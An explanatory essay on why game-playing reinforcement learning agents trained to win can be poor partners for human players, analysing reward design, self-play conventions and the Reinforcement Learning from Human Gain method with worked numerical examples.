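# Why game agents trained to win can be poor partners for people, and the case for modelling the partner's own goals

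## How agents learn to win games, and what a human teammate wants

A game agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions in a game. The most famous ones are known for beating people. In March 2016, DeepMind's agent AlphaGo defeated the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on the subject, opens with this match. By 2019 other agents had beaten professionals at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

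Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, note that studios often use agents to replace human players, for instance when someone drops out or when finding enough players takes too long. An agent that learned to win then shares a team with a person, for whom winning may be only part of the reason to play. Research on human-AI teams also tends to focus on winning. In the experiments that *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) surveys, the most common arrangement is one person and one AI trying to win a game together.

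### Learning from a reward

Developers usually train game agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. In the video game *Overcooked*, for example, players control cooks who prepare and serve dishes together. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for two cooks. The pair earns 20 points for each soup, which they make by putting three onions in a pot, letting the soup cook for 20 time steps, dishing it up and serving it.

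Suppose the agent controls one of the cooks. The state of the game at each step includes where both cooks stand, what each holds, and how full the pots are. The agent can move in four directions, stay put, or use whatever it faces. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into one of those actions, usually by giving each action a probability. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, here 20 when either cook serves a soup and 0 otherwise.

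A single reward is a poor guide to good play, because the step that earned it may lie far back. Training therefore works with the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. At γ = 0.99, a 20-point soup delivered after 20 steps adds about 16.4 points to the return.

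The value function V(s) is the average return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. Suppose the agent is holding an onion at a pot that needs one more. In this invented example, dropping the onion in leads to an average return of 33, and wandering off leads to 24. If the current policy drops the onion in two times out of three, the value of the state is 30. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state, so dropping the onion in has an advantage of +3 and wandering off has an advantage of −6. Over many games, training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in small steps.

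Every quantity in this chain comes from the reward. If the reward in the kitchen game depends only on soups, the other cook's enjoyment doesn't affect any advantage, so training doesn't push the agent to increase or decrease it.

In longer games, a win or loss comes too late and too rarely for an agent to learn much from it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. Li and colleagues describe agents that play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. The agents' designers set the team's probability of winning as the objective and added rewards for events such as picking up or capturing the flag. Such agents still count as win-maximising because their training reward measures only success at the task.

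The example has left out the second cook, whose actions also affect how much return the agent can expect. Somebody has to play this partner during training, and human volunteers are too slow and too expensive. The usual solution is self-play, in which the agent trains with and against copies of itself. The alternative is a human model, a program that imitates human play. Carroll and colleagues built theirs by behaviour cloning. They recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout and fitted a model to predict a person's next action from the state of the kitchen.

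Other human models use far more data, and one of the larger datasets comes from the card game Hanabi. Two to five players cooperate, and each sees everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on one another's hints about what to play or discard. The best possible score is 25, and in the usual research version three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained models to imitate human play using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. Models trained by imitation alone played badly in unfamiliar positions, so the researchers improved them by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the human style.

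### Honor of Kings and what its players are after

Much of the evidence about human goals comes from a busier game, Honor of Kings, which is a multiplayer online battle arena. In this genre, two teams of five meet on a symmetrical map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Three lanes lined with defensive turrets connect the two bases. Between the lanes are jungle areas, where players gain resources by killing monsters. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the opposing base, and a match lasts about 10 to 20 minutes.

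Along the way the game keeps personal statistics, and players care about them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 experienced players what they wanted to achieve in a match. Half of the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each could vote for up to five goals, from a list of eight or of their own making. Victory made the top five, together with four personal goals:

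- a high MVP ("most valuable player") score, which grades individual performance
- a high rate of participation in team fights
- more highlights, such as killing two or more enemies in quick succession
- more resources.

The MVP score received more votes than victory did. This result is striking, but the sample was small, and the votes show only that players have a goal, not how many wins they would give up for it.

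To train an agent on such goals, a designer has to turn them into numbers. Gao and colleagues' version, which they call the human reward, gives +1 when the person kills an enemy hero, −1 when the person dies, +2 for a multiple kill and +1 for collecting certain bonuses from the jungle. The task reward of Wukong, the win-maximising Honor of Kings agent the team started with, gives kills and deaths the same weights as the human reward does. But the task reward also rewards attacking turrets and gives +4 for destroying the enemy base, while the human reward counts only what the person achieves.

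### The coin

Gao and colleagues argue that training agents to win does not by itself give their human partners a better game, because the objective includes nothing about those partners. They call such an objective "self-centered". In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), they treat the person's experience as a set of goals the person pursues during the task, and train the agent to help advance those goals while keeping its ability to win.

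The argument rests on a toy example in which an agent and a person stand on either side of an obstacle and must together obtain a coin. Only the agent can move the obstacle. It can push the obstacle towards the person, walk through and take the coin, or pull the obstacle to its own side so that the person can take the coin. In a conference presentation of the same work, Gao and colleagues score the two outcomes. The task reward is +1 whoever takes the coin, but the human experience is +0 if the agent takes it and +1 if the person does.

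In the kitchen example, both actions lead to the same return, so neither has an advantage over the other. A win-maximising agent therefore has no reason to prefer letting the person in or shutting them out, and small differences would decide what it does. If the agent's own path to the coin is a few steps shorter, discounting alone will push the policy towards taking it.

The +1 for the person in this illustration is an assumption. Some people would be content to watch the agent fetch the coin, and a person who cared only about the coin's value to the team would lose nothing. The example does show, more narrowly, that a perfect task score is possible even when the person does nothing.

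### Three complaints about AI teammates

Gao and colleagues describe agents that dominate the collaboration, behave in unintended or detrimental ways, and leave their partners with a poor experience. They mention these problems together, but an agent can have one without the others.

Dominance means that the agent does so much of the task, or takes so many of its resources, that the person has little part in it. The coin scene is the extreme case. In a smaller example from an Honor of Kings test match, a player wanted a jungle monster, but Wukong competed for it and the player didn't get it.

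Unintended behaviour is anything an agent does that its designers did not plan or that its partner cannot use. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Yet the hint takes nothing away from the partner, who still plays half of the cards.

Only the person playing can judge whether an agent is a good partner, so researchers have to collect ratings, choices or comments. Winning does not guarantee a good rating. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports on a version of chess in which a person and an AI played on the same side as "brain" and "hand", and the person chose who took which role on every move. The pairs won 13 of 21 games and lost 4, but the players rated their satisfaction with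 the AI at 2.72 on average, slightly below the middle of the scale. Because the players controlled the roles, the rating is probably not due to the AI dominating the game. This is still weak evidence, because there were few games and the ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.73). The study also had no human partners for comparison, so it is unclear whether 2.72 is low for this kind of chess.

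Some recent questionnaires measure these complaints separately. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reported the task score and also had people rate their AI teammates on fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance. Of these ratings, work balance is the closest to a measure of dominance, and satisfaction is the closest to a measure of the overall experience.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops rating scales for such teams, gives reasons both for and against giving weight to a person's own goals when judging the experience. In its account of teamwork, people must feel that they are active members who contribute something, which they would not feel if the agent dominated. They must also set aside personal goals that get in the way of the shared one. On this view, an agent that always yields the monster might improve a player's statistics and still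 fall short as a teammate.

Researchers who study these games use "harm" to mean that the human partner plays worse, loses control over what happens, or enjoys the game less.

### Misfit and indifference

Two different faults in training can produce these complaints, and they call for different repairs.

The first is misfit, which means that the agent's policy earns its return only if the partner acts in a certain way, and people act differently. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why this fault stayed hidden for so long. In one tree, the agent and the person are opponents. The agent assumes the person will play perfectly and takes the branch that secures 3 points, but the person blunders and the agent gets 7. In the other tree, they share a payoff. The agent again assumes perfect play and takes the branch that could bring 8, but the person's mistake leaves both with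 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Agents trained through self-play could therefore score even better when human opponents made mistakes, so competitive games did not expose the misfit.

The same thing happens in the kitchen. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. Given the layout, it is efficient for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to deliver the soup. But the person, who is near the dishes, goes for a dish instead. An agent whose policy assumes an optimal partner keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser as if the person will still fetch the onion, and nobody brings it.

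Hanabi agents can play far better with themselves than with others. Dizdarević and colleagues report that methods built on self-play average 24.61 points out of 25, but that the conventions behind such scores often fail with unfamiliar partners.

Some of these failures don't involve a subtle convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributes most failures with new partners in the original research kitchen to poor state coverage, which means that the agents had seen too few of the situations a new partner creates. Such agents are still poor partners, but the problem is easier to fix because they lack practice more than insight into people. In the paper's redesigned kitchen, where cooks have different information, practice across many situations was not enough on its own.

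The second fault is indifference. The agent could predict the person well, but its reward gives it no reason to do anything for the person's sake. The coin scene shows indifference without misfit, since the agent may know for certain that the person would like to pick up the coin, and the two actions still earn the same reward. The contested monster can also be read this way. If the monster's resources help the team about equally in either player's hands, foreseeing that the person wants it gives the agent no reason to yield it.

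An agent can get better at predicting its human partner and still be indifferent to that person's goals, as the definitions in Gao and colleagues make explicit. They use "self-centered" both for agents that train only with other agents and for agents that train with people in order to complete the task. In the second case the expected return takes the human's policy into account, but it still includes only task rewards. Such an agent learns to work around a slow cook or a reckless hero because doing so wins games. It learns to help the person towards a highlight only where the highlight helps the team.

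Players' complaints seldom show which fault caused them. One participant wrote that Wukong agents "rarely paid attention to my gameplay behavior", and another felt "isolated and undervalued". Both remarks could describe either an agent that cannot read its partner or one that is indifferent to the partner's goals. Wukong may have both faults, since it trained in teams made up only of agents and was rewarded only for the task. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to give the agent an accurate human model and leave the reward unchanged. Any problems that then disappeared would have been due to misfit, and indifference would be the most likely cause of those that remained.

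## Why a reward for winning leaves out the human partner

An accurate human model would not change what a win-maximising agent is training for. The reason lies in the agent's objective, which is the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. For an agent that trains only with other agents, Gao and colleagues write the objective as the expected return from a state s:

V(s) = E[G | s, π]

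E stands for the expected value, G for the return, and π for the policies of all the agents on the team. When a person joins the team, the person's policy πᴴ enters as well:

V(s) = E[G | s, π, πᴴ]

πᴴ belongs there because the person's actions affect how the game goes. But G is still the same sum of task rewards. The human reward has a return of its own, Gᴴ = R₁ᴴ + γR₂ᴴ + γ²R₃ᴴ + …, and Gᴴ appears in neither formula.

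If two policies have the same expected task return, the objective ranks them equally, even when one lets the person reach every personal goal and the other lets them reach none. If one policy has a slightly higher task return, training favours it, however many personal goals it prevents the person from reaching. A human model can correct misfit by giving the agent a better estimate of πᴴ, but the indifference remains because G is unchanged.

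To make the person's goals count, a designer can add the human return with a weight w:

J(s) = E[G + w·Gᴴ | s, π, πᴴ]

When w = 0, this is the win-maximising objective again. Gao and colleagues start from the same sum, call the weight α, and then change how the agent gets credit for the human part.

### A contested monster

Suppose an agent and a person on the same team both go for a jungle monster. In this invented example, the kill is worth 1 to the team whoever makes it. The agent succeeds with probability 0.95 and the person with probability 0.85, and if the attempt fails, the enemy gets the monster. The person would like to make the kill, so doing so also earns them a human reward of 1.

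| The agent's choice | Expected task reward | Expected human reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the monster | 0.95 | 0 |
| Leave it to the person | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A win-maximising agent compares its 0.95 chance of securing a monster with the person's 0.85 and takes the monster. It makes the same choice every time, rather than sharing the monsters in proportion to skill. Over 20 such monsters, it takes all 20 and secures 19 on average. The person would have secured 17, so the team gains two monsters while the person goes from 17 to none. An agent that is only a little better at everything can therefore dominate by doing everything.

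If the agent gives weight w to the person's success, leaving the monster is worth 0.85 + 0.85w. This exceeds the 0.95 from taking it once w is above 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12. In general, w has to exceed the task reward the team gives up divided by the human reward the person gains. For a weaker player who succeeds only half the time, w would have to be above 0.9. An agent with w fixed at 0.2 would therefore leave monsters to a strong player but keep taking them from a weak one, who probably needs the help more.

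If the agent and the person are equally likely to succeed, the task reward is the same either way, as with the coin, so any positive w makes the agent yield.

In this example, a more accurate human model makes the person's game worse. An agent trained only with copies of itself learns to predict that its partner will also succeed 95% of the time, so it has no reason to take the monster rather than leave it. Training with an accurate human model corrects that figure to 85%, and the agent then takes the monster every time. Better prediction would help both players in other cases, such as the kitchen, where an agent that predicted the person would go for a dish could fetch the onion itself.

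### Intermediate rewards and credit

So far the agent has received the same reward whoever killed the monster. If it gets credit only for what its own hero does, leaving the monster earns it nothing. It then compares 0.95 with 0.85w and yields only if w is above 1.12.

This matters because of the smaller rewards that designers add to the one for winning. Gao and colleagues list 17 items in Wukong's task reward, including these:

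| Event | Task reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.005 |
| Attacking a monster | 0.1 |
| Landing the last hit on a minion (a weak computer-controlled soldier) | 0.2 |
| Killing an enemy hero | 1 |
| Assisting in a kill | 1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Destroying the enemy base | 4 |

On this scale, 800 gold or 20 last hits count as much as destroying the enemy base. They also come much sooner. Wukong's discount factor is 0.998, so if the base falls 1,000 steps from now, its 4 points add only about 0.54 to the current return, less than the 0.6 from three last hits now.

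Only one hero can land the last hit on a minion, so if that hero alone gets the reward, the agent has a reason to land it before its human teammate does. An assist earns as much as a kill, however, so an agent that has joined a fight has no reason to race for the final blow. It also has no reason to leave the final blow to a human teammate who needs it for a double kill. The table doesn't show whether each reward goes to one hero or to the whole team, so it's unclear how strongly Wukong's training encouraged this kind of rivalry.

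The designers of another agent dealt with rivalry directly. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game much like Honor of Kings. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. Some rewards, such as 5 for a win, went to all five heroes. Others, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold, went only to the hero who earned them. A setting called team spirit, written τ, then blended each hero's own reward ρ with the team's average reward ρ̄:

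r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five share their rewards equally. Berner and colleagues began training at 0.3, because an individual reward reflects more clearly whether a hero's own fighting has improved. They later raised τ to 1.0 so that the heroes would choose actions for the success of the whole team.

OpenAI Five trained without people, but we can apply the same formula to the contested monster. If the person is one of the team's five players and the game credits the 1 point to whoever secures the monster, the agent's expected reward is as follows.

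| Team spirit τ | Agent takes the monster | Agent leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

At τ = 1 the agent no longer gains anything from getting the credit itself. It still takes the monster, because 0.19 is more than 0.17, and the two figures have the same ratio as 0.95 and 0.85. Sharing the reward also leaves out the person's own goals. The team's average includes the person's gold because gold helps the team win, and the agent values that gold exactly as much as its own.

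Designers could instead drop the intermediate rewards and reward only winning. Berner and colleagues tried this in a small experiment. The resulting agent consistently beat a bot that followed hand-written rules, but it needed far more practice than an agent with the usual rewards. An agent rewarded only for winning would no longer compete for gold and last hits for their own sake, but it would still take the monster whenever doing so made a win more likely.

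### Private conventions

A reward for winning leaves out the human partner's goals, and self-play can also make the agent a poor match for how that partner plays. In a cooperative game, self-play controls both players and searches for the pair of policies that earns the highest return together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9.

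Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. Neither agent can score higher by switching. A separately trained partner may have settled on any of the nine 1-point levers, so the chance of a match is one in nine and the expected score is about 0.11. Two strangers would do much better with the 0.9-point lever, which is the only one that stands out. Self-play steers agents away from that lever because it scores less when an agent plays with a copy of itself.

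The agents' habit of pulling the fourth lever is a convention in the philosopher David Lewis's sense: a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the term in the same sense. Driving on the left is also a convention, but a visitor can see which side other people drive on. Nothing in the lever game would lead a newcomer to the fourth lever.

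*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. In cooperative games it does matter, because the partners' policies have to be compatible. For example, two robots heading towards each other pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. If one has learned to go left and the other right, they collide, even though each would have passed a copy of itself safely.

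Hu and colleagues propose a change to self-play called other-play. Each training game randomly relabels the equivalent levers, separately for each player. An agent that favours a particular 1-point lever now matches its partner only one time in nine, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever instead. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners.

People may still be difficult partners for these agents. Other-play assumes that the partner also trained to cooperate with strangers and that the two players have no labels in common. A person might pull the leftmost lever and expect others to do the same. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that methods designed to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them. To work with people, an agent may have to learn the conventions people already use, which requires data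 on human play.

### Rewarding an agent for other agents' welfare

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds the welfare of others to the agent's reward. The paper addresses side effects, the harm an agent does because its objective leaves something out. In the main setup, one agent learns and finishes a task, and then other agents with fixed policies use the same space. The learning agent receives its usual reward plus, at the end, the return the others can expect from the state it leaves behind. Weights called "caring coefficients" set how much each part counts.

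One simulation takes place in a shared kitchen, where an agent loses 1 point for every step. The first cook prepares food with peanuts, and the next cook is allergic to them. An agent with the ordinary reward leaves the mess, and the next cook can't make a meal. A second type considers future users but assumes they will be like itself, so it spends one extra step on cleaning, which doesn't help someone with an allergy. The considerate agent spends two extra steps disinfecting the kitchen, and the next cook is no worse off.

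The agent that expects others to be like itself makes a mistake similar to that of self-play, even though its reward includes the future of the kitchen. To consider others, an agent must therefore have both a reward that counts their welfare and an accurate idea of what they need.

The considerate agent also learns to help. When the next cook plans to bake cookies, the agent uses one step to turn on the oven, which saves that cook two steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version of the reward that counts only losses, so the agent gains nothing by leaving others better off than they were at the start. Such an agent would have no reason to preheat the oven. As a teammate in a game, it might avoid spoiling the person's chances without ever helping them towards a highlight.

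An experiment in the paper's preprint (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) is closer to a shared game, because two agents act at the same time. Each has to make a box in a factory that opens with a single key. One agent, the partner, follows a fixed policy. The other is learning, and it receives its own reward plus a weighted share of the partner's.

| Weight on the partner's reward | Agent's total | Partner's total | Sum |
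|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the agent gives almost no weight to its partner's score, it leaves with the key and the partner can't finish. The agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the partner 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make it do so. As in the monster example, where the agent lost 0.10 and the person gained 0.85, the agent helps when the weight is greater than its own loss divided by its partner's gain. When the weight is above 1, the agent lets its partner use the key first. The agent then loses 8 points and the partner gains 8, so their combined score stays the same.

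Even higher weights can be wasteful. In the 2022 version, where the agents act one after the other, an agent with a high caring coefficient carried extra materials to the factory for its successor. It lost more reward by doing this than its successor gained, so their average reward fell.

Most of the harm in the key experiment disappears at a tiny weight because the agent gives up so little by returning the key. A contested monster or a lost fight could set a team back much more. The designers also know the exact rewards of the agents in these experiments, but they would have to estimate a person's goals, and a wrong estimate can lead the agent to do harm. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may also be on different scales. Doubling every human reward has the same effect as doubling w, so a weight such as 0.12 means little until someone decides how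 many points a highlight is worth.

Gao and colleagues cite *Be Considerate* when they warn that agents focused on their own rewards can give people a poor experience. *Be Considerate* is good support for the claim about incentives, but it had no human participants, so it provides no evidence about how people would feel.

### When the gap closes

If the person wants only to win, the human return equals the task return, and the combined objective is (1 + w) times the original. Because 1 + w is positive, the same policy is best under both objectives. For such a player, an agent that takes every monster is doing the right thing. Gao and colleagues' survey suggests that many players have other goals too, but a player's priorities may change from one match to the next.

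The gap also closes in practice when helping the person is the best way to win. Suppose the person's hero can make better use of the monster's gold than the agent's can. If the monster is worth 1.2 to the team when the person gets it and 1 when the agent does, leaving it has an expected task reward of 1.02, so a win-maximising agent leaves it. The two choices break even when the monster is worth about 12% more to the team if the person gets it.

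A win-maximising agent can't kill a monster and attack a turret at once, so it may leave the monster to a less reliable teammate and do something more valuable elsewhere. This limits the agent's dominance on a large map with plenty to do, but less so in a small kitchen, or late in a match when both teams are fighting over the same objective.

Gao and colleagues also treat the person's policy as fixed while the agent trains, but real people may respond to how their teammates treat them. Someone who never gets a monster may stop trying, play carelessly or leave. When OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, opponents abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won. Berner and colleagues note that people often quit when they were losing, so the figure is little evidence of how unhappy teammates behave. Still, if the human model included quitting, any policy that drove the person away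 would have a lower expected task return. The agent would then have a reason to let the person have some monsters, but only as many as it took to keep them useful to the team.

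## A training method that rewards an agent for its partner's gains

RLHG rewards an agent for helping a person beyond what winning requires. Gao and colleagues start from Wukong, which already plays well, and continue its training with the combined objective from the monster example, E[G + αGᴴ], with α in place of w. The method doesn't infer what people want, so a designer has to supply the human reward.

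### The human reward

For Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues built the human reward from the top four personal goals in their survey.

| Goal | What the person does | Weight | Same item and weight in Wukong's task reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High MVP score | Kills an enemy hero | 1 | Yes |
| High MVP score | Dies | −1 | Yes |
| High MVP score | Assists in a kill | 1 | Yes |
| High MVP score | Attacks an enemy hero | 0.3 | Yes |
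| High MVP score | Keeps their health up | 3 | Yes |
| High participation | Takes part in team fights | 1 | No |
| More highlights | Makes a double kill or better | 2 | No |
| More resources | Gets a red or blue buff (a temporary bonus) | 1 | No |
| More resources | Gets a health cake (which restores health) | 1 | No |

The health item uses the hero's health raised to the fourth power, so a hero at half health scores a sixteenth as much as one at full health.

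Five of the nine items, which make up the whole MVP part of the table, also appear in the task reward with the same weights. Much of what RLHG adds is therefore extra weight on the person's share of things that Wukong's designers already considered useful for winning. This probably makes the two parts of the objective easier to combine than if players wanted something unrelated to winning, such as exploring the map.

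However, Gao and colleagues set the extra weight, α, to 2, which is large. A double kill by the person earns 2 points for the kills and 2 for the highlight, and α doubles this to 8, twice the 4 points for destroying the enemy base. The person's death subtracts 2 points through the human reward, while the agent's own death subtracts 1, so the agent can score higher by dying in the person's place.

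### Credit for what the person does alone

People can reach many of these goals without help. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of winning a duel whatever the agent does, and the kill earns a human reward of 1. If the agent is walking in circles nearby when the person wins, that reward still counts toward the agent's return, so training may make the agent more likely to walk in circles.

Gao and colleagues call this the human-agent credit assignment problem. They warn that it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour and even make it lose its ability to win. On their conference poster, they add that an agent easily comes across goals that people can readily reach by themselves. A designer could rewrite the human reward to count only successes the agent contributed to, but this would take a lot of expert knowledge about the game.

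Their comparison method, Human Reward Enhancement (HRE), uses the combined objective without any special correction. It changes the policy at each step in this direction:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) · (A(s, a) + αAᴴ(s, a))]

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change to the policy's adjustable numbers that makes action a more likely. The bracket sets the size and direction of that change. A is the task advantage, and Aᴴ is its counterpart for the human reward:

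Aᴴ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − Vᴴ(s)

Qᴴ(s, a) is the expected human return after the agent takes action a in state s, and Vᴴ is the value function for the human return, which HRE trains a network to predict.

That subtraction already removes much of the credit problem. In the duel, Vᴴ is 0.9, so the agent's actions get a human advantage of +0.1 when the person wins and −0.9 when the person loses. Nine wins and one loss add up to zero, so on average HRE gives the agent no credit for a duel it didn't affect. Over a few games, though, the person may win every time, and training will then slightly favour whatever the agent was doing. This noise shrinks as the number of games grows.

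### Stage one: the baseline

RLHG separates what the agent contributes from what the person would have achieved with the original agent as a partner. In the first stage, Gao and colleagues freeze Wukong's policy, π₀, and put four Wukong agents in a team with a human model called JueWu-SL. They record games and train a network to predict the person's human return from each point. This prediction is the human primitive value:

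V₀ᴴ(s) = E[Gᴴ | s, π₀, πᴴ]

The network learns from temporal-difference errors. At each step, training moves its prediction towards the human's next reward plus the discounted prediction for the following state. When the network stops improving, the researchers freeze it and use it as the baseline for the second stage.

The "primitive" baseline, V₀ᴴ, depends on Wukong as well as the person, so it doesn't measure what the person would achieve alone. If Wukong often takes monsters that the person wants, V₀ᴴ is low, and a new agent can produce a gain just by staying out of the way. That would be an improvement for a player who complains that their partner dominates, but it doesn't prove that the agent actively helped.

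### Stage two: the gain

The human gain of an action is the expected human return after that action minus the baseline:

Δ(s, a) = Qᴴ(s, a) − V₀ᴴ(s)

Gao and colleagues call actions with a gain above zero "effective enhancement". Actions with a gain of zero or less are "invalid enhancement", because they leave the person no better off than with Wukong or make things worse. A second network, the gain network, learns the average gain of the effective actions in each state, written here as Δ⁺(s). RLHG then replaces HRE's human advantage with

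Âᴴ(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − Δ⁺(s)

An action therefore has a positive human advantage only if it helps more than the average helpful action does.

Gao and colleagues give the second stage as a loop:

1. Four copies of the agent being trained play games alongside the human model.
2. The program computes the task return G and the human return Gᴴ from each step of those games.
3. The task advantage is G minus the prediction of the ordinary value network.
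4. The gain is Gᴴ minus the frozen baseline.
5. The human advantage is the gain minus the gain network's prediction.
6. The program updates the policy with the task advantage plus α times the human advantage.
7. It updates the value network on the task return. It updates the gain network only if the gain was above zero.

This loop calculates each gain from the outcome of one game, whereas the definition averages over all the ways the game could continue. In the duel, the gain is +0.1 after a win and −0.9 after a loss. Because the filter works on single games, it keeps lucky wins as if the agent had helped. The gain network learns only from these wins, so it predicts a gain of 0.1 even though no action by the agent makes any difference.

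With that prediction, the human advantage in the duel is 0 after a win and −1 after a loss. RLHG no longer credits the agent when the person wins alone, as Gao and colleagues wanted, but it now penalises the agent more heavily when the person loses alone. The human advantage averages −0.1 for every action, so the duel still gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

### Reading the partner and switching modes

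The agent has no access to the human model's policy, so it has to infer what the person is trying to do from their play. Gao and colleagues feed a record of recent play into an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and carries a summary forward from step to step. Theirs reads 16 steps at a time and has 4,096 units. The record covers heroes, jungle monsters, match statistics and parts of the map, but not the details of individual minions or turrets.

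The resulting summary, called a human policy embedding, goes into the baseline network, the gain network and the agent's policy. The researchers add new units with random starting values to one of the policy network's internal layers so that the embedding can fit into a policy Wukong had already learned. The gain network ends with an absolute-value function, so its predictions can't be negative. The baseline and gain networks each make separate predictions for the four goals, just as Wukong's value network does for different parts of the task reward.

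This design lets the agent respond differently to different people, but it trained with only one partner, JueWu-SL. That partner was trained by supervised learning, plays at about the level of the top 1% of players, and did not change during the agent's training. Although the games varied a lot because there are more than 100 heroes, the agent never trained with a beginner or with someone who adapts to their teammates.

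When the agent trained only in games with the human model, it became somewhat worse at winning. Gao and colleagues therefore put a human model on the team in 50% of the training games (β = 50) and used only agents in the rest. The policy receives an input called the task gate, which is 1 in games with the human model, where it trains to help the person, and 0 in the others, where it trains only on the task.

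The gate can also switch the agent's behaviour after training. Wukong's original value network estimates how well the game is going for the team. If this estimate, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is above a threshold ξ, the gate is set to 1 and the agent helps the person. Otherwise it is set to 0 and the agent plays to win. The agent always helps at ξ = 0 and never helps at ξ = 1. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing ξ according to how much the person cares about winning.

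This rule withholds help when the team is behind, which makes sense for someone who wants above all to win. But a weaker player's team is probably behind more often, so with the same threshold that player would get less help than a strong one.

The first stage of training took 12 hours and the second took 40, on a cluster with 49,600 processor cores and 288 NVIDIA V100 graphics cards. The total was about 15,000 hours of graphics-card time. Gao and colleagues say that their method can be applied directly to any pre-trained agent, but few research groups could repeat the experiment at this scale.

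### One state, three actions

An invented example shows how the two methods score the same behaviour. The person is in a fight. The agent can help, follow the person without doing anything useful, or leave for another part of the map, and its current policy makes the three actions equally likely. All three give the same task return. The expected human return is 6 if the agent helps, 4 if it follows idly and 3 if it leaves. With Wukong as the partner, the expected human return is 4.

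For HRE, the value of the state is the average of 6, 4 and 3, or about 4.33. For RLHG, only helping has a positive gain, so the average positive gain is 2.

| Action | Expected human return | Gain over the baseline | RLHG advantage | HRE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Follow idly | 4 | 0 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Leave | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1.33 |

The penalty for idle following looks much larger in the RLHG column, where its advantage is −2 instead of −0.33. Helping has an advantage of 0 in that column, so a game in which the agent helps doesn't by itself make helping more likely. Helping becomes more likely only because the other two actions become less likely.

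Yet the HRE advantage is about 1.67 higher than the RLHG advantage in every row. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so training can only move probability from one action to another. If it moves 0.02 from leaving to helping, the human part of the objective improves by 0.02 × (1.67 + 1.33) = 0.06 using the HRE column, and by 0.02 × (0 + 3) = 0.06 using the RLHG column.

### The same expected update

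The example is a case of a standard result about policy gradients. Let b(s) be any quantity that depends on the state but not on the action the agent is about to take. Subtracting b(s) from every advantage changes the expected update by

−Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇ log π(a|s) · b(s)

where the sum runs over all actions. Because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, the two π's cancel and leave

−b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = −b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = −b(s) · ∇1 = 0

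The probabilities add up to 1 however the policy changes, so the last gradient is zero.

RLHG's human advantage is Qᴴ(s, a) − V₀ᴴ(s) − Δ⁺(s), and HRE's is Qᴴ(s, a) − Vᴴ(s). Both use the same Qᴴ, the only term that depends on the action. The networks that predict the baseline and the positive gain use only what happened before the agent chose its action. The two methods therefore have the same expected update for the same policy.

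If RLHG and HRE both started from Wukong and made exact updates of equal size, they would produce the same sequence of agents. This follows from the policy update that Gao and colleagues print, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. An agent trained with RLHG would then follow a person around all game as readily as one trained with HRE, provided that following increased the human return.

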